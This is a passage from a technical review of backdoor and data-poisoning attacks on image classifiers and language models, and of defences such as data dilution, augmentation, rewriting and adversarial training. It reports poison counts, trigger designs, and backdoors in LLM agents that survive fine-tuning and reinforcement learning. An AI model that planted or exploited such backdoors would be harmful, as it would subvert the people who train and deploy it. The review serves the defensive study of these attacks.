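The usual evidence for the share hypothesis comes from papers that plot the ASR against the poison rate, and in many of them the ASR falls with the rate. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked an object detector and found that the ASR climbed with the rate and levelled off above 0.9 per cent. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three backdoors in a model that answers questions about pictures failed completely when 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports almost complete control of a policy trained to imitate an expert's actions once 2.31 per cent of its dataset carried a red patch.

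All three changed the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size. Cutting the rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent also removes nine tenths of the poisoned examples, so the same fall would be expected under the count hypothesis. The results are useful to a defender who can remove poisoned examples, but they provide little evidence about whether adding clean data would help.

Some attacks also fall outside the informative range. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found an ASR of at least 96 per cent on two simple image datasets at every poisoning rate it tried, up to 20 per cent. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) poisoned 10 per cent of the target class with two clean-label attacks and got ASRs of 48 and 2 per cent. For its main experiments, it poisoned 50 per cent of the class. A threshold measured on one attack therefore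 can't be applied to another, whichever hypothesis is right.

Earlier work on language models mostly assumed the share hypothesis. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) let the attacker control 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, and as little as 0.001 per cent for the gibberish attack. Souly and colleagues point out that it trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so it could not show what happens when the amount of clean data grows. To poison 0.1 per cent of the data for Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, an attacker would have to produce 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as they used.

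The share of poisoned data does seem to determine how much a model's general quality declines. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's predictions on clean text worsen as more of its training data is corrupted, and found that the decline follows a power law in the poisoned share. They did not study triggers. Diluting bad data can therefore make a model better overall while leaving a backdoor in place.

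### How much poison the theory requires

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a proof in favour of the count hypothesis. They consider a learner that fits its whole training set without error and has features that clean data never use, such as a direction in which every clean example is zero. If the trigger switches on one of those features, the learner can fit the clean examples and the poisoned ones independently. The attack then succeeds with high probability once the poison count reaches the order of

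(1/ε) · (VC + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the attacker can accept failure, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the learner can fit. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the poison can be a vanishing fraction of the training set. It is of little use for calculating how many poisoned examples an attack needs in practice, because VC is enormous for a modern network and the constant in front is unspecified. Manoj and Blum call the room for such extra rules "memorisation capacity" and show that learning problems without it cannot have this kind of backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough in some cases for both kinds of model.

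The share hypothesis also has theoretical support. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs q clean examples to classify an input accurately, no defence can tolerate more than n/q poisoned examples in a training set of n, up to a constant factor. They prove this for several simple problems. The intuition is that once the poisoned share reaches 1/q, a random sample of q examples can be expected to contain a poisoned one. If q is 1,000, the limit is around 50 poisoned examples in 50,000, and doubling the set doubles the limit.

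The two results are compatible because they concern different learners. Manoj and Blum describe ordinary training that fits every example, including the poisoned ones. Wang and colleagues describe the best possible defence against an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples. A larger training set improves the best protection a defence could achieve, but ordinary training does not come close to it.

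The defences that come closest, according to Wang and colleagues, train many models on separate parts of the data and take a majority vote. With parts of 1,000 pictures, a set of 50,000 supports 50 models, and each poisoned picture can corrupt only the model trained on its part. Doubling the set gives 100 models of the same quality, so an attacker has to corrupt about twice as many to win the vote. Extra clean data does protect here, because the defender uses it to train more models. It would not be enough in the running example, where 1 per cent of the pictures are poisoned. Each part would contain ten poisoned pictures on average, and still five after doubling the set with clean ones.

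*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) concludes that an attack's success depends jointly on the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) use a small, exactly solvable model to calculate how much stronger the trigger must be when the share is smaller. If the model's features are fixed, cutting the share a hundredfold means the trigger must be ten times as strong. If the model learns its features from the data, as modern networks do, the required strength grows with the fourth root of the reduction, so the same cut requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong.

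They offer this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count, though it does not make the count quite constant. A smaller share still needs a somewhat stronger trigger (19 per cent stronger if clean data doubles the set), so on their account dilution helps the defender a little. Their analysis considers the point where the loss is lowest, but not the number of steps taken to reach it, which puts it close to the weight-decay case in the table. In the model in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a larger share strengthens what the learner picks up from a weak trigger but can reduce what it picks up from a strong one.

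### Clean training after the poison

The experiments above mix clean and poisoned examples throughout training, but clean data has a different effect when it comes after the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, the ASR slowly declined. The speed of the decline depended on how they had spaced the poison, even though the ASR was close to 100 per cent in every case when the clean training began. They had too few runs to say which spacing makes the backdoor last longest.

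Order mattered more in fine-tuning. When the team put all the poisoned examples first, Llama's ASR fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Poison at the end worked well with at least 100 examples, but 20 were too few. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples when less clean fine-tuning had come before it, and the team has no good explanation for that. Late poison did much worse when the learning rate shrank over the run, because the last updates were small.

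A few examples aimed at the unwanted behaviour weakened the backdoor faster than ordinary clean data. In GPT-3.5-turbo models with the language-switching backdoor, fine-tuning on about 100 German questions with English answers brought the ASR below 30 per cent. In Pythia, 250 updates on data of this kind took it nearly to zero. These examples did not contain the trigger, but the team knew what the backdoor did, which a defender normally does not. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a comparable result, in which clean preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) deactivated a backdoor planted during the preceding fine-tuning.

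Other backdoors survive the full sequence. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token pretraining set so that an agent would run an attacker's command. They then put the model through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In a 4-billion-parameter model, with an ordinary file path as the trigger, the ASR was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The poisoned documents in this case stated the rule in plain prose. Documents that imitated conversations left an ASR of only 3.2 per cent. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker wrote the poison therefore cannot rely on later clean training to remove the backdoor.

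### Harder backdoors and larger models

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for more complex behaviour or for models beyond 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise disputes a common reading of the study, that it shows 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

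The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that behaviours that are harder to plant need far more poisoned data. With a rare string as the trigger, one 4-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 20 per cent when 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned. When they cut the poisoned data to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent, the ASR fell to 1.4 per cent. That is still ten times the number of documents that reliably planted the gibberish backdoor, although the models, documents and measures of success all differ. They kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens, so the count and the share fell together, and the experiment does not show which caused the drop in ASR. The amount of poisoned data needed also depends on the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested backdoors that activated only when several strings, up to ten, appeared together, and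 the attacker needed more poisoned examples as the number of strings rose.

Larger models seem to help the attacker. In the same experiments by Hu and colleagues, with the file-path trigger, the final ASR rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. All three models had the same amount of clean and poisoned data, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples can explain the difference.

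### What a larger training set buys

If a defender trains for a single pass over a large mixed dataset, the evidence favours the count hypothesis, so extra clean data should improve general accuracy but give little protection from a backdoor. The question is more open for small classifiers that train for many epochs, where weight decay or a fixed number of steps could make the share matter. None of the work discussed here varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold on an image benchmark while holding the poison and the training schedule fixed.

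Where the new data comes from may matter more than how much there is. Suppose an attacker's pages make up the same tiny fraction of every web crawl. If a crawl contained 100 of their documents, that would be too few for the gibberish attack to work. A crawl three times the size would contain 300, which is more than enough, even though the poison share is the same. Souly and colleagues conclude that a larger dataset gives attackers more places to insert poison, while the amount they need barely grows.

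Poisoning such a crawl can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its 400 million captioned web images, for about 60 dollars. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* estimates that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27 per cent of a typical pretraining set. Anthropic notes that attackers have mostly been limited by getting access to the data, since anyone sure of placing one page could make it longer.

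As calculated earlier, new data lowers the poisoned share whenever it contains a smaller proportion of poisoned examples than the existing data. Under the count hypothesis, lowering the share is not enough, because every poisoned example added helps the attacker. A defender who does not know which hypothesis applies should therefore judge new data by how many poisoned examples it might contain, and prefer a small source that attackers cannot reach to a large one that they can.

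## Choosing and applying data augmentation

A defender with no trusted source of clean data can still augment the existing pictures. Most augmentations barely change the share of poisoned pictures, so their value as a defence depends on how they affect the trigger and the label paired with it. In the formulas below, x_i and x_j are two training pictures, y_i and y_j are their labels, and x̃ and ỹ are the picture and label the model trains on.

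### Flips and crops

Flips and crops apply a random transformation, T, and keep the label:

x̃ = T(x_i), ỹ = y_i

A flip moves a patch from one corner to another, where the model can still learn it. The common crop for CIFAR-10 damages a corner patch about 69 per cent of the time, as calculated earlier. It does much less to a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, because it shifts the picture by at most 4 pixels in each direction. At least 77 per cent of the pattern survives, and the picture keeps the attacker's label.

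### Mixup

Mixup gives the pictures and their labels the same weights, λ and 1 − λ:

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Mixup does little to separate a trigger from its label because it weakens both together. If it mixes a patched deer labelled "truck" at a weight of 0.3 with a ship at 0.7, the patch shows at 30 per cent of its strength and the label is 30 per cent "truck". If the attacker had instead blended a pattern into the deer at α = 0.2, the pattern would drop to 0.06, with the same 30 per cent label.

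*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), a defence for training on partly labelled data, uses mixup only to recover accuracy and notes that blending does not destroy the trigger pattern. Two other steps cut the attack success rate from 90 to 1 per cent. When the defence does blend images, it gives the trusted ones the larger weight.

Mixup can average more than two pictures. With four pictures and equal weights, the patch and its label each count for a quarter.

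### Cutout and MaxUp

Cutout blacks out a box and keeps the label:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_i, ỹ = y_i

M is a grid of ones with zeros inside the box. A 16-by-16 box centred on a random pixel completely covers a 4-by-4 corner patch about one time in 16, and misses it entirely more than 85 per cent of the time. Random crops damage a corner patch far more often. If a pattern fills the image, a 16-by-16 box removes at most a quarter of it.

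MaxUp makes several altered versions of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss:

min over θ of E[ max over j of L(θ, x̃_ij, y_i) ]

With four cutout versions of each picture, the chance that at least one covers the whole corner patch rises to about 23 per cent. MaxUp would tend to pick that version because, once the model has begun to learn the backdoor, a patched deer labelled "truck" has a low loss when the patch shows and a high loss when the cutout hides it. This follows from MaxUp's rule of picking the version with the highest loss, but Borgnia and colleagues did not test MaxUp on patches. If the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, every version keeps most of it, so picking among them does less to remove it.

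### CutMix

CutMix pastes a box from one picture into another:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_i + (1 − M) ⊙ x_j

ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

The box covers a fraction 1 − λ of the picture's area, so each of its sides is √(1 − λ) times the picture's. For λ = 0.75, the box on a CIFAR-10 picture is 16 by 16 pixels, or 25 per cent of the area. Suppose it falls on the bottom right quarter, x_i is a ship, and x_j is a deer labelled "truck" with the patch in that corner. The new picture shows the patch at full strength, but the weight on the target label, "truck", falls from 100 to 25 per cent, and "ship" gets the other 75 per cent. If the loop pastes the ship's corner onto the deer instead, the patch disappears and the label is 75 per cent "truck".

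CutMix works on patches at least partly because it can give a small label weight to a patch at full strength, whereas mixup gives a small weight only to a faint patch. CutMix loses this advantage when the trigger is spread evenly over the picture, because the fraction of the pattern that remains visible then equals its label weight. A lower average label weight cannot be the whole reason CutMix works on patches. Averaged over all the boxes CutMix can draw, a corner patch that stays whole still carries more than half of the label weight for "truck", much as it does under mixup.

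### Results on patch triggers

Borgnia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on CIFAR-10. They put 4-by-4 patches on pictures in one class without changing the labels, then measured how often the network gave patched pictures from one other class the target label. They patched either all 5,000 pictures in the class (10 per cent of the training set) or 500 of them (1 per cent). The figures are averages over four runs.

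| Training | ASR, 5,000 patched | Clean accuracy | ASR, 500 patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

The nine-point gain from CutMix mostly recovers accuracy lost to the attack. When every truck in the training set has a patch, the network can learn the patch and ignore what a truck looks like. It then misclassifies most trucks without a patch, which make up a tenth of the test set. CutMix produces pieces of truck without the patch, so the network has to learn what a truck looks like too. Mixup doesn't do this, because every truck in a blend keeps its patch. With only 500 patched pictures, the attack had reduced accuracy very little, and CutMix raised it by one point.

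In a longer follow-up, *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment over 20 runs with the patch at a random position in each picture. With the whole class patched, the ASR was 98.3 per cent at baseline, 99.8 per cent with mixup and 14.1 per cent with CutMix. With a tenth of the class patched, the figures were 45.6, 23.9 and 7.0 per cent. The ranking held, but the large changes suggest that the four-run figures are only approximate. Two filters intended to remove poisoned pictures barely helped with a tenth of the class patched, leaving ASRs of 48.3 and 44.0 per cent.

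The follow-up also tested two stronger clean-label attacks. Mixup reduced the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack from 65 per cent to 25, and CutMix reduced it to 15. For a hidden-trigger attack, whose poisoned training pictures do not show the patch, the rate fell from 60 per cent to 20 with mixup and 10 with CutMix. The 2021 paper *Survey: Image Mixing and Deleting for Data Augmentation* overstates the protection when it calls backdoor attacks ineffective under both methods. It cites this line of work, in which mixup gave no protection once the attacker had patched the whole class.

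None of these attacks changes a label. A plain patch works better with wrong labels, so CutMix may not bring the ASR down to 7 per cent against a dirty-label attack. The experiments also assume a single attacker, whereas Datta and colleagues tested CutMix against up to 100.

### A different ranking on a targeted attack

Borgnia and colleagues also tested augmentation against Witches' Brew, a targeted clean-label attack that alters 1 per cent of the training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. These changes push the network's training updates towards those that would make it misclassify a test image chosen by the attacker. In the adaptive version, the attacker computes the changes on a network trained with the defender's augmentation. The baseline already included flips and crops.

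| Training | Basic attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| mixup of four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Mixup did better than CutMix against the basic Witches' Brew attack. Borgnia and colleagues suggest this is probably because the attack needs the network to make a small exception around one picture. Mixup trains the network to change its predictions gradually between examples, which makes such exceptions less likely. A patch backdoor doesn't need an exception, because the patch is a feature that many pictures share.

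The order of mixup and CutMix reversed again when the attacker adapted, this time in favour of CutMix. Mixup keeps the whole alteration in every blend, only fainter, so the attacker can plan for it. CutMix removes a box from the picture, and the attacker cannot know which part will be lost.

These explanations are conjectures, and there is little evidence for the second. Each run had a single target picture, so with 20 runs the margin of error on a figure near 60 per cent is over 20 points either way, and the gap between 72 and 60 per cent could be chance. Twenty yes-or-no results can only give multiples of 5 per cent, so some of the adaptive figures probably come from a different number of runs.

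The drop from 90 to 5 per cent is too large to be chance, but the two methods that achieved it lowered accuracy by five to six percentage points. The paper's title says there is no accuracy trade-off, but this is true only of the milder methods. In the follow-up's tests on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the basic attack still succeeded in three of ten trials when four pictures were mixed.

### Adding noise for a guarantee

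The DP-InstaHide method averages k pictures with equal weights and adds random noise to the result:

x̃ = (x_1 + … + x_k)/k + η

The noise, η, comes from a Laplace distribution of scale σ, measured in units where no two pictures are more than 1 apart. Borgnia and colleagues prove that the mixed dataset is then differentially private. Changing one original picture can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where

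ε ≤ T/(kσ)

and T is the number of mixed pictures that the defender generates. For the same noise, mixing k pictures makes this bound k times smaller.

An earlier theorem turns privacy into protection from poisoning. If the attacker alters m pictures, then

attacker's cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−mε) × cost before poisoning

The guarantee can be applied, for example, to the fraction of triggered inputs on which the attack fails. If the attack fails on 99 per cent of them before poisoning and mε is 0.1, it must still fail on at least about 90 per cent afterwards. The guarantee covers every kind of trigger and every adaptive attacker, because the proof uses only the number of altered pictures, not their share of the training set.

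Getting mε anywhere near 0.1 is difficult. With 500 poisoned pictures, ε would have to be 0.0002. If 50,000 pictures are mixed four at a time into 50,000 mixtures with σ = 1, which is enough noise to obscure every picture, the exact version of the formula gives an ε of about 1.1. That puts mε over 500, which makes the guarantee worthless. Making fresh mixtures in every epoch raises T and weakens the guarantee further.

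Borgnia and colleagues note that such defences usually do better in practice than the theorem's worst case. When they combined MaxUp with noise of 16 brightness levels, the adaptive Witches' Brew attack failed completely. But the proof covers only mixup with Laplace noise, and they tested the added noise against Witches' Brew, not against backdoor triggers.

### Faint and whole-image triggers

Triggers spread over the whole image give less consistent results. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) compares mixup and cutout on six triggers, but it uses them to repair networks that already have a backdoor rather than during training on poisoned data.

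| Trigger | ASR before repair | After mixup | After cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch in a corner | 100% | 68% | 28% |
| Small square computed from the network | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Corner patch, clean-label attack | 99% | 94% | 73% |
| Random noise over the whole picture | 100% | 99% | 15% |
| Faint stripes over the whole picture | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Reflection over the whole picture | 95% | 9% | 92% |

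The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when its alterations resemble the trigger. This fits the results for the reflection trigger, which looks like a mixup blend, and the patch triggers, which look like cutout's squares, but not for the random noise trigger, where mixup failed and cutout worked. This kind of repair fine-tunes the network on clean pictures, which contain no trigger for the augmentation to hide, so some of the improvement may come from the fine-tuning alone.

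Ordinary file compression can damage faint triggers too, because it discards fine detail. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed poisoned datasets before training on them. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the ASR was 12.5 per cent for FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the picture's frequencies, 44.2 per cent for BppAttack, which slightly coarsens the colours, and 77.6 per cent for WaNet, which warps the picture. WaNet's ASR was only 16.7 per cent with MobileNetV2, so compression is an unreliable defence even against a fixed trigger.

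Compression also fails against an attacker who plans for it. Li and colleagues made a trigger out of the compression by preserving more detail in some squares of the picture than in others, and reached an ASR of 100 per cent in the same CIFAR-10 test. Blurring the test pictures reduced the ASR only to 98.7 per cent. On traffic signs, the ASR was still 89 to 96 per cent after recompressing the files as JPEGs at the default quality. The attacker has to control how the poisoned files are compressed, which someone who publishes a dataset can do.

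### Brain recordings, text and code

The clearest negative result outside images comes from brain recordings. *Active Poisoning* (2024) tested adding noise, rescaling the signal, shifting its frequencies and weakening some channels, and found no significant protection in general. The models trained on both the transformed recordings and the poisoned originals. A defender who keeps every poisoned original should expect little protection from adding altered copies, as the earlier calculation for stored copies suggests.

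For text, a defender can have a language model rewrite the training examples. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, replaced every fine-tuning example with a rewritten version before training. Across five backdoors and four models, their ASR, the fraction of triggered prompts that got a harmful answer, averaged 74.6 per cent without a defence and 41.0 per cent after plain paraphrasing. Showing the rewriting model similar harmless examples lowered it to 30.7 per cent, but this requires a trusted collection of them. In one timing test, that version increased the total time from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Rewriting can remove the trigger, the harmful content or both, and the averages don't show which mattered more.

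Changing the prompt after training was less effective in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Paraphrasing lowered the ASR of an emoji trigger only from 100 to 94.9 per cent and reduced the proportion of acceptable answers from 82.8 to 66.4 per cent. Deleting fewer than 10 per cent of the prompt's tokens left the ASR above 90 per cent in most cases, and deleting a larger share degraded even a clean model's answers. The attacker in these tests controlled the training procedure, so a backdoor planted through data alone might be easier to disrupt.

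The form of the trigger limits both methods. According to *Probe before You Talk* (2025), checks based on deleting words suit only single-word triggers, and paraphrasing works only if rewording removes the trigger. In program code, the trigger can be a particular way of writing the code that doesn't change what the program does. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) describes such triggers, which an attacker can design to survive automatic formatting, style checks and the removal of duplicates.

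### Attackers who use augmentation themselves

An attacker can also train the trigger on augmented images. In *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024), adding a small amount of weak augmentation when training the trigger-generating network raised the attack success rate by 3.5 percentage points. Stronger augmentation made it harder to learn an effective trigger, especially for classes with few examples, so it is harder for an attacker to prepare for a strong augmentation defence than a mild one.

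Some pipelines use an image generator to make extra training pictures, which gives the attacker another place to insert poison. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that existing clean-label triggers worked less well on generated pictures than on natural ones. They then put the trigger into the generator's internal representation of the picture, and the attack success rate rose by 46.43 per cent on average.

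Their explanation is that a clean model recognises the true class of a generated picture more confidently despite the trigger, so a model in training has less need to learn the trigger. On one dataset the confidence was 0.45 for generated pictures and 0.33 for natural ones. On another the figures were 0.30 and 0.29, a gap too small to explain much.

### Backdoors in augmentation code

Augmentation code can plant a backdoor in a clean dataset. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a routine that rotates randomly selected pictures by 45 degrees and changes their labels to class 0. On CIFAR-10, the trained network put every rotated test picture in class 0, and its clean accuracy was 94.7 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent with non-malicious code. Inspecting the stored dataset would not reveal the attack, because the code poisons the pictures only during training.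 Adding CutMix or crops afterwards would not undo the rotation. The paper also uses CutMix as the trigger, with an attack success rate above 99 per cent. The false labels are harder to notice in that case because genuine CutMix changes labels too.

Two other versions leave the labels unchanged. In the first, the attacker trains an image generator to add the trigger, so the backdoor is hidden in the generator's weights and can't be found by reading the code. Accuracy fell sharply, on handwritten digits from 99.3 to 83.3 per cent at best. The second version targets AugMix, a method that chains and blends simple transformations with random settings. The attacker instead chooses the settings so that a clean batch changes the network in nearly the same way as a poisoned batch would. This version reached an ASR of 95.8 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 83.8 to 79.1 per cent.

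The AugMix attack produces normal images with correct labels, so a defender can detect it only by inspecting the code. The generator attack is visible only in its output. Rance and colleagues therefore advise checking both the code and the output. Mixup and CutMix need only a few lines of code, so a defender can avoid most of the risk by writing their own implementation.

### Choosing by trigger type

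CutMix, added to ordinary flips and crops, is the best-supported defence against a small trigger patch in one place, and it barely reduces accuracy. It is less certain to work when the attacker has copied the patch into all four corners, because the pasted box has to cover nearly the whole image to hide every copy, although CutMix still mixes the labels. Cutout is a poor substitute because it rarely covers a corner and never changes the label.

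No augmentation has comparable support against a faint pattern blended over the whole picture. A defender can compress all training and test pictures in the same way and add mixup, but should test the combination on several patterns before relying on it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* reports that frequency-based detectors and purification handle blended triggers better than methods built for patches do, though an adaptive attacker can evade the detectors. Triggers that rotate or warp the picture are even harder to defend against, because a rotated picture stays rotated after cropping or mixing.

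For text, rewriting the training examples is worth trying if the trigger is likely to be a rare word or string. It is unlikely to help if the trigger is a style or structure that a faithful rewrite would preserve.

If the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like, CutMix is a sensible default for images because it adds little overhead, and a defence that processes images at test time can supplement it. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) reports that its test-time defence protects better than shrinking and padding each image, across small, large, blended and scattered triggers. Four-way mixup and MaxUp are worth the loss of accuracy mainly when the defender is also worried about a targeted attack such as Witches' Brew.

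## Adversarial training against altered inputs

MaxUp makes a few random versions of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. Adversarial training instead uses the network's gradients to search for a change that raises the loss, and the defender decides beforehand which changes to permit. Researchers disagree about whether this stops backdoors, largely because they permitted different changes in their experiments.

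### The inner search

The most common permitted set is the L∞ ball, in which every pixel value may move by at most ε. The search begins with a change δ close to zero and repeats one step:

δ ← clip(δ + a · sign(g), −ε, ε)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, a is the step size, and "clip" keeps each pixel's total change within ε. This method is called projected gradient descent. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels out of 255 (papers write 8/255), a is 2, and the loop takes five steps. A pixel that starts at 100 and whose gradient stays positive moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108.

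An L2 limit applies to the change as a whole. The search follows the gradient itself and shrinks δ whenever the square root of its summed squares exceeds ε. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a limit of 128 levels (128/255) allows every value to change by about 2.3 levels, or only the 27 values in a 3-by-3 patch to change by about 25 levels each.

Spatial adversarial training moves pixels instead of recolouring them. The search adjusts a flow field, which tells each pixel in the new picture where in the old one to take its colour from, and a second term in the objective restrains the movement. The budget limits how far the field's parameters may depart from those that leave the picture unchanged. Perceptual adversarial training measures the change through a network's internal activations, φ:

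d(x′, x) = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂

In the version that Gao and colleagues used, φ comes from the same network that the defender is training.

Whichever set the defender permits, the weight update is the same:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇θ L(θ, x′_i, y_i)

The label y_i is the one recorded in the file, whether or not it is correct. The altered pictures replace the originals, so the poison share in the running example stays at 1 per cent. Any protection must therefore come from the search's effect on the trigger.

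### When the search damages a trigger

Once the network has begun to learn the backdoor, the search can raise the loss on a patched deer image labelled "truck" most quickly by weakening the patch, much as MaxUp would pick a version that hides it. If the permitted alterations can hide the patch, the network seldom trains on an intact trigger. If they can't, it trains on slightly weakened triggers, always labelled "truck", and may learn to recognise the trigger more reliably.

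A bold patch survives small colour changes, but a blended pattern is much weaker. If the pattern and the picture differ by 80 levels on average, blending at α = 0.1 shifts pixel values by an average of only 8 levels, and a change of 4 levels can cancel half of that shift.

Displacement should have the opposite effect. Shifting a checkerboard with one-pixel squares by half a pixel averages black and white into grey, while the same shift leaves a large cartoon face recognisable. This arithmetic leaves out how the network combines pixels, and the trigger is undamaged at test time, so only experiments can show the actual effect.

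### Evidence that it strengthens backdoors

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially with an L∞ limit. The limit was 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They put a small sticker in the corner of 5 per cent of the training pictures, all from the target class and correctly labelled. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 pictures, or half the class.

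| Dataset | ASR, normal training | ASR, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, normal | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 0 to 48.9 per cent, but it also made backdoor attacks with little poisoned data or a small trigger much more successful. With 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 15.2 to 88.9 per cent, and with a single-pixel trigger it rose from 31.1 to 69.8 per cent. Training with an L2 limit gave the same ASR as the L∞ limit, 99.9 per cent, and Weng and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in each layer made no real difference.

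Their explanation is that ordinary pictures contain fragile features, which predict the label well but can be reversed by a small change. The inner search reverses them at every step, so the network learns to rely instead on features that survive, such as the overall shape of an object. A sticker also survives, and it always appears with the target label.

Turner and colleagues made a clean-label patch attack work by making the real features of the poisoned pictures harder to use. Adversarial training has a similar effect on every picture in the training set, so it can help the attack.

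The evidence for the mechanism is thin. Weng and colleagues support it with saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a prediction, for one benign and one poisoned ImageNet image. A NeurIPS reviewer called the analysis of causes too preliminary for that reason. The mechanism also fits poorly with one of their own results. A trigger that removes the blue from a few pixels is fragile by their account, yet adversarial training raised its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 33.5 to 72.4 per cent.

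The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) argues for a narrower claim than a general trade-off, that robust models learn triggers more readily when the triggers agree with the class. This claim is safer because the main experiments are all clean-label. A dirty-label patch usually reaches an attack success rate near 100 per cent on its own, so adversarial training could hardly raise it.

Adversarial training might make a network more resistant to backdoors. Manoj and Blum ran a small test on handwritten digits, using an "X" pattern as the trigger and 0 as the target label. With normal training, the backdoor succeeded every time, even when only 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. With adversarial training, it succeeded between 0 and 5 per cent of the time at every poisoning level they tried. The adversarially trained network's error on its training set rose from 2 per cent without poison to 7 per cent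 with 5 per cent poisoned, about what one would expect if it had failed to learn the poisoned examples. The result may not carry over to photographs, which are harder to classify robustly than handwritten digits.

Weng and colleagues also report that adversarial training undermines two filters that look for poisoned pictures in a network's activations. When the attacker had poisoned 5, 1 and 0.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data, 50.1, 10.6 and 5.2 per cent of the pictures that the first filter removed were poisoned. This is no better than chance, since all the poison is in one class out of ten and removing pictures from that class at random would have given 50, 10 and 5 per cent. However, the adversarially trained networks faced a clean-label attack and the normally trained ones a dirty-label attack, so the correct labels may explain part of the difference.

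### The type of change matters

Gao and colleagues suspected that the earlier results depended on which alterations were permitted, so they compared all four kinds. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The main patch attack added a 3-by-3 checkerboard to 0.5 per cent of the pictures and kept their correct labels. The blended attack faded a Hello Kitty image into 5 per cent of the pictures and gave them false labels.

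Against the checkerboard trigger, L∞ training behaved as Weng and colleagues had described. The ASR rose with the budget and was 100 per cent at 12/255, where clean accuracy had fallen to about 80 per cent. The ASR dropped to nearly zero only at 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70 per cent. Spatial training at the smallest budget, 0.025, cut the ASR to 3.03 per cent and kept accuracy at 84.21 per cent.

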